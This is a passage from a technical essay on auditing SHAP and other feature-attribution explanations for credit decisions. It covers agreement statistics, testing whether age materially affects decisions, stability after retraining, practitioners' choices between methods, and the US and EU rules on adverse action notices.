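The two top-four lists share three factors, so their agreement is .75. The first method ranks length of residence third and the second ranks it last, and the applicant would learn about income only from the second. Agreement of .75 is only slightly above the .67 that unrelated rankings of six factors would average at this depth.

Both lists are valid, but one compares the applicant with people who barely qualified and the other with everyone who applied. For a scorecard that only adds up points, marginal SHAP gives the same shortfalls with the sign reversed if its background data come from the same comparison group. Choosing a background for SHAP is therefore the same decision as choosing between these two methods.

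The commentary also accepts any method that gives "substantially similar" results to either of these, but it doesn't specify a statistic for similarity. A lender could measure how often the two accepted methods agree on its own applicants, then require a new method to agree with one of them at least as often. This would base the standard on variation the commentary already allows, though it isn't a legal test.

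Rerun agreement matters just as much here. Hwang and colleagues describe an applicant whom a fixed model predicts to be a bad credit risk. SHAP's top three factors are credit amount, existing credit lines and loan duration in one run, but savings, checking account status and credit history in another. If a lender ran SHAP once and copied the result into a notice, the stated reasons would depend on the random seed. When reruns disagree like this, the lender needs more samples before it can send any list.

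### The legal position in late 2026

The commentary still requires lenders to give accurate reasons, although the CFPB has withdrawn two explanations of what this means for AI. *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) covered credit decisions based on complex algorithms. The other explanation (CFPB, 2023) considered whether lenders that use AI may rely on the CFPB's sample checklist of reasons when the listed reasons are inaccurate. The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* gives May 12, 2025 as the withdrawal date for both.

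Regulation B changed on July 21, 2026. According to the law firm Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*, the new rule eliminates the "effects test", under which a neutral policy could be unlawful because it disproportionately harmed a protected group. It also narrows the ban on discouraging applicants and restricts special-purpose credit programs. None of these three changes concerns adverse action notices. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers sued over the rule on October 29, as Rouzer (2026) reports in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*.

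Losing the effects test probably affects discrimination audits more than notices. If unequal outcomes count for less under Regulation B, it matters more whether a model uses either a protected attribute or a substitute for it.

State law can require a different comparison. *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (Crosman, 2026) reports that from January 2027, Colorado will require banks to show customers all the data that AI used to deny them a loan or an account. This requirement has no cutoff, so an auditor can't use top-k agreement to show that a bank has met it.

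Article 86 of the European Union's 2024 AI Act gives a right to explanation to people who are significantly affected by a decision based on certain high-risk systems, including those that assess creditworthiness. They can ask for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and "the main elements of the decision", but the article doesn't specify how many elements are "main". The original text made the right applicable from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the rules for high-risk systems, so the right may apply later.

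Another part of the Act requires documentation of known or foreseeable circumstances that may create risks. Caraker and colleagues argue that this requirement already covers the tendency of rankings to change when a lender retrains a model.

### Whether one feature mattered

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act permits lenders to consider age in certain credit scoring systems. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a model with 20 features relies materially on age. Methods E and F rank the other 19 features in the same order, but E ranks age 15th and F ranks it 4th. The 11 features in between are therefore each one place lower in F's ranking.

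Only the 11 pairs that combine age with one of those features are discordant, out of 190, so Kendall's tau is $1 - 22/190 = 0.88$. The two lists share all but one feature at every depth from 4 to 14 and agree completely at every other depth. RBO at $p = 0.9$ is therefore

$$1 - (1-p)\sum_{d=4}^{14} \frac{p^{d-1}}{d} = 0.93.$$

| Statistic | Value | Chance level |
|---|---|---|
| RBO, $p = 0.9$ | .93 | .44 |
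| Spearman's rho | .90 | 0 |
| Top-10 overlap | .90 | .50 |
| Kendall's tau | .88 | 0 |
| Top-3 overlap | 1 | .15 |

The methods disagree about the importance of age, which is what the audit is about. Age would appear among the four main factors if the auditor used F, but in the bottom third of the list if the auditor used E. Anyone who saw only this table would miss that difference and conclude that the methods agree.

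Changing $p$ or the weights wouldn't solve this, because none of these statistics depends on what the features are called. If we swapped the labels "age" and "length of residence" in both lists, every value in the table would stay the same, but the methods might now agree about age. A single feature also has little influence on a statistic that covers 20. Even if age moved from last place to first, tau would still be 0.80.

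The auditor should therefore look at the scores for age itself. Suppose the model predicts the probability of default, and the auditor has decided that an effect below .01 (one percentage point) is immaterial. E gives age an average score of .004, with a standard deviation of .001 over reruns. The right response then depends on F's result:

| F's score for age | Standard deviation over reruns | What the auditor should conclude |
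|---|---|---|
| .030 | .002 | The methods disagree about whether age is material |
| .030 | .020 | F's score is too noisy to use without more samples |
| .006 | .001 | Both scores are below .01, so the difference in rank hardly matters |

In each case the ranks are 15 and 4. If the disagreement is real, running more attribution methods and taking a vote is a poor way to settle it. The auditor can instead change only the age in real applications and record how much the predicted probability moves and whether the decision changes.

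A direct test can also put an upper limit on how often age matters. If changing the age would alter a fraction $r$ of decisions, the probability of finding no altered decision in $n$ randomly chosen applications is $(1-r)^n$, which is 5% when $r$ is about $3/n$. If 3,000 applications produce no altered decision, the auditor can say with 95% confidence that the age changes tested would alter fewer than about 0.1% of decisions. The auditor should test applicants near the cutoff separately, because a small effect of age can alter only their decisions and could alter many of them.

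The claim "age plays no material part" requires this kind of limit. Low ranks for age from two methods don't provide it, since both methods could have missed the effect.

Changing only the age doesn't show whether a model relies on substitutes for it. For example, credit histories tend to get longer with age, and a model could use that length without using age. *Fed's AI Warning Puts Banks' Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports a Federal Reserve warning that rent and employment records can serve as proxies in lending. The auditor can check how well the other inputs predict age, then change or remove the best predictors together.

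Caraker and colleagues call audits that use SHAP to look for proxies "provably unreliable" when features are correlated, because retraining can reverse the conclusion. That risk doesn't make a direct test of the deployed model unreliable, but the test's result may no longer hold once the lender retrains the model.

### Replacing a costly method

As with text similarity and influence, this comparison has to measure how much of the slower method's top $k$ appears in the faster method's top $K$, not the reverse. $K$ can be much larger than $k$ if the faster method only selects candidates for the slower one to score, but $K$ has to equal $k$ if the faster method replaces the slower one.

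Suppose a lender wants all four of the slower method's main reasons to appear among the faster method's top eight, out of 20 features. By chance, an average of 8/20, or .40, of those reasons would appear there. An average share of .95 would be far above chance, but one reason could still be missing for a fifth of the applicants. The lender should therefore also count the applicants for whom at least one reason is missing.

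This check requires few runs. If reasons were missing for at least 5% of applicants, a random sample of 59 would have less than a 5% chance of including no such case ($.95^{59} = .048$). Explaining 59 inputs with SHAP would take under ten minutes on the data-centre GPU that Hwang and colleagues used. The sample has to come from the same kind of applicants the lender will use the method on, and a rare group may need its own sample.

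Some reasons may be missing only because the original method's results vary between runs, so the auditor should run it several times on the same applicants and count how often reasons from one run are missing from another at the same depths. The comparison also can't show that the original method is right, and a faithful replacement will reproduce its errors.

### Whether the reasons have changed

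Lenders retrain their models regularly, so an auditor may want to know whether last year's findings still hold. Unchanged predictions are weak evidence that they do. In *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) trained a linear regression and a random forest on a diabetes dataset. The two models agreed on 94% of predictions, but their SHAP explanations for the same prediction could still differ.

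To isolate a change in the model, the auditor should keep everything else the same, including the inputs, the method and its settings. SHAP's background data are easy to overlook. If the software takes them from the latest training data, SHAP scores can change even when the model hasn't.

The auditor can then compare the two models' explanations for each applicant, and count an explanation as changed if the difference is larger than 95% of the differences between the old model's reruns. About 5% of applicants would exceed this threshold even if nothing had changed. If 24% exceed it, the reasons have probably changed for at least a fifth of the applicants ($(.24 - .05)/.95 = .20$). The new model's reruns should be about as consistent as the old one's, since extra noise could also push applicants over the threshold.

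Some change in rankings after retraining is normal. Caraker and colleagues found unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets. Their example is a credit model that uses both income and the debt-to-income ratio, which are usually strongly correlated. Over 20 retrainings on the same data, SHAP could rank income first about half the time and the ratio first otherwise. The main reason given in an applicant's notice would then depend on the training seed.

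Even so, the auditor can't dismiss the change as noise, because the new model may really rely more on the ratio. If it does, its applicants should be told about the ratio. The auditor can separately test whether new data or a new design caused the change, or whether another seed would have done the same, by retraining several copies on the same data.

Caraker and colleagues recommend averaging SHAP scores over many retrained models and reporting a tie where the average can't separate two features. The number of models needed depends on the average gap between the two features' scores, $\Delta$, and the standard deviation of that gap across models, $\sigma$:

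$$M \ge 2.71\,\frac{\sigma^2}{\Delta^2}.$$

If the gap is half its standard deviation, this gives 11 models. With normally distributed scores, the average would then put the pair in the wrong order about 5% of the time.

Such an average is useful for describing what a lender's training process tends to produce. It is less suitable for an adverse action notice, because Regulation B's commentary requires the notice to describe the factors "actually considered or scored". Unless the lender makes its decisions with the whole group of models, it used only one of them to turn down the applicant, and the average describes them all.

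### How practitioners choose between explanations

Few practitioners seem to have a procedure for handling disagreement. Besides their interviews, Krishna and colleagues ran an online study with 24 or 25 participants (they report both numbers) from universities and companies. Each participant saw five pairs of explanations of a neural network's predictions on COMPAS. Participants who thought a pair disagreed chose the explanation they would rely on or answered that it depended.

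In 68% of responses, participants judged that the two explanations mostly or completely disagreed. They chose KernelSHAP in 67% of the disagreements where it was an option, and Gradient × Input in 7%. Their reasons fell into three main groups:

- One method was better in general, for example because of its theory or because it was newer (33%).
- One explanation matched their intuition better (32%).
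- LIME and SHAP were better suited to tabular data (23%).

None of these reasons involves testing the model. Relying on intuition is especially risky in an audit, because an auditor who always prefers the more plausible explanation will tend to discard unexpected findings. One participant noticed that Gradient × Input gave weight only to age and race, and thought this might indicate biased data. That was a reason to test those two features, whichever method the participant preferred.

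Krishna and colleagues also asked participants how they resolved disagreements in their own work. Of the 14 who said they encountered them, seven used personal rules of thumb, such as picking a favourite method, five described no way of resolving them, and two said they would use a measure such as fidelity to the model. The paper combines the first two groups when it reports that 86% used arbitrary heuristics or no method, but that is only 12 people, so the exact percentage means little.

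### Explanations from an interested party

So far, we have assumed that the auditor chooses the methods, but in a dispute the explanation often comes from the organisation whose decision is being challenged. Bordt and colleagues distinguish cooperative settings, such as developers debugging their own model, from adversarial ones, such as an applicant contesting a bank's refusal. They argue that explanations produced after the decision can't settle an adversarial dispute.

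They argue that a model owner may be able to shape an explanation to suit its own interests, because there is no single correct explanation. An examiner who objects can't show that the owner's explanation is wrong without a true one to compare it with.

Reading the explanation closely doesn't help much either. On a breast cancer dataset, Bordt and colleagues compared SHAP explanations of a classifier with 96% accuracy to explanations of the same classifier trained on random labels. The two were hard to tell apart, so a plausible explanation doesn't show that the model learned a real pattern.

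The examiner could test whether the explanation matches the model's behaviour, but would need query access to the model. Bordt and colleagues argue that the explanation is then redundant, because the examiner could use the same access to measure how the model treats different groups, on data the examiner chooses. They think this holds even if the owner discloses the source code and training data, because the examiner would still have no standard for a correct explanation.

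One reply is that most applicants can't query the model, so the notice may be all they have. If it cites delinquent debts and the applicant has none, the applicant can challenge the data without knowing whether the ranking was fair. This is a good reason to require notices, but a notice only helps with errors the applicant can recognise, and it doesn't help someone if it omits the reason that mattered most.

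A regulator could also fix the method, baseline and settings in advance. Such a rule can limit an organisation's discretion, as accounting standards do, even if no choice is uniquely correct, as Bordt and colleagues object. The commentary on Regulation B leaves lenders more freedom, since it accepts two baselines and anything substantially similar. The organisation would still control the model, so fixing the method would reduce the problem without removing it.

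Finally, attribution can help an examiner choose which features to test when there are too many to test them all. Bordt and colleagues concede much of this point. They accept that an examiner's tests may resemble explanation methods, as long as the examiner designs and runs them. They also say it isn't yet clear which legally relevant properties an examiner can assess through queries alone.

The objection is therefore strongest against explanations that the auditor can't reproduce. Agreement between two such explanations is weak evidence, because the same party chose the methods and decided which results to disclose. Agreement is stronger evidence if the auditor chose both methods before seeing any results and ran them independently.

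### What an audit report should state

A report that cites agreement between attribution methods should include:

- the claim that the comparison supports, and the model version and inputs it covers
- what each method computes, including its baseline and whether the ranking uses signed or absolute scores
- who chose and ran the methods, and whether they made that choice before seeing the results
- the statistic and its settings, such as $k$ or $p$, the length of the lists and the treatment of ties
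- the chance level, and each method's rerun agreement on the same inputs
- how agreement varies between inputs, including the worst cases
- the rank, score and rerun spread of every feature that the claim names
- the results of direct tests on the model, with the smallest effect they could have detected
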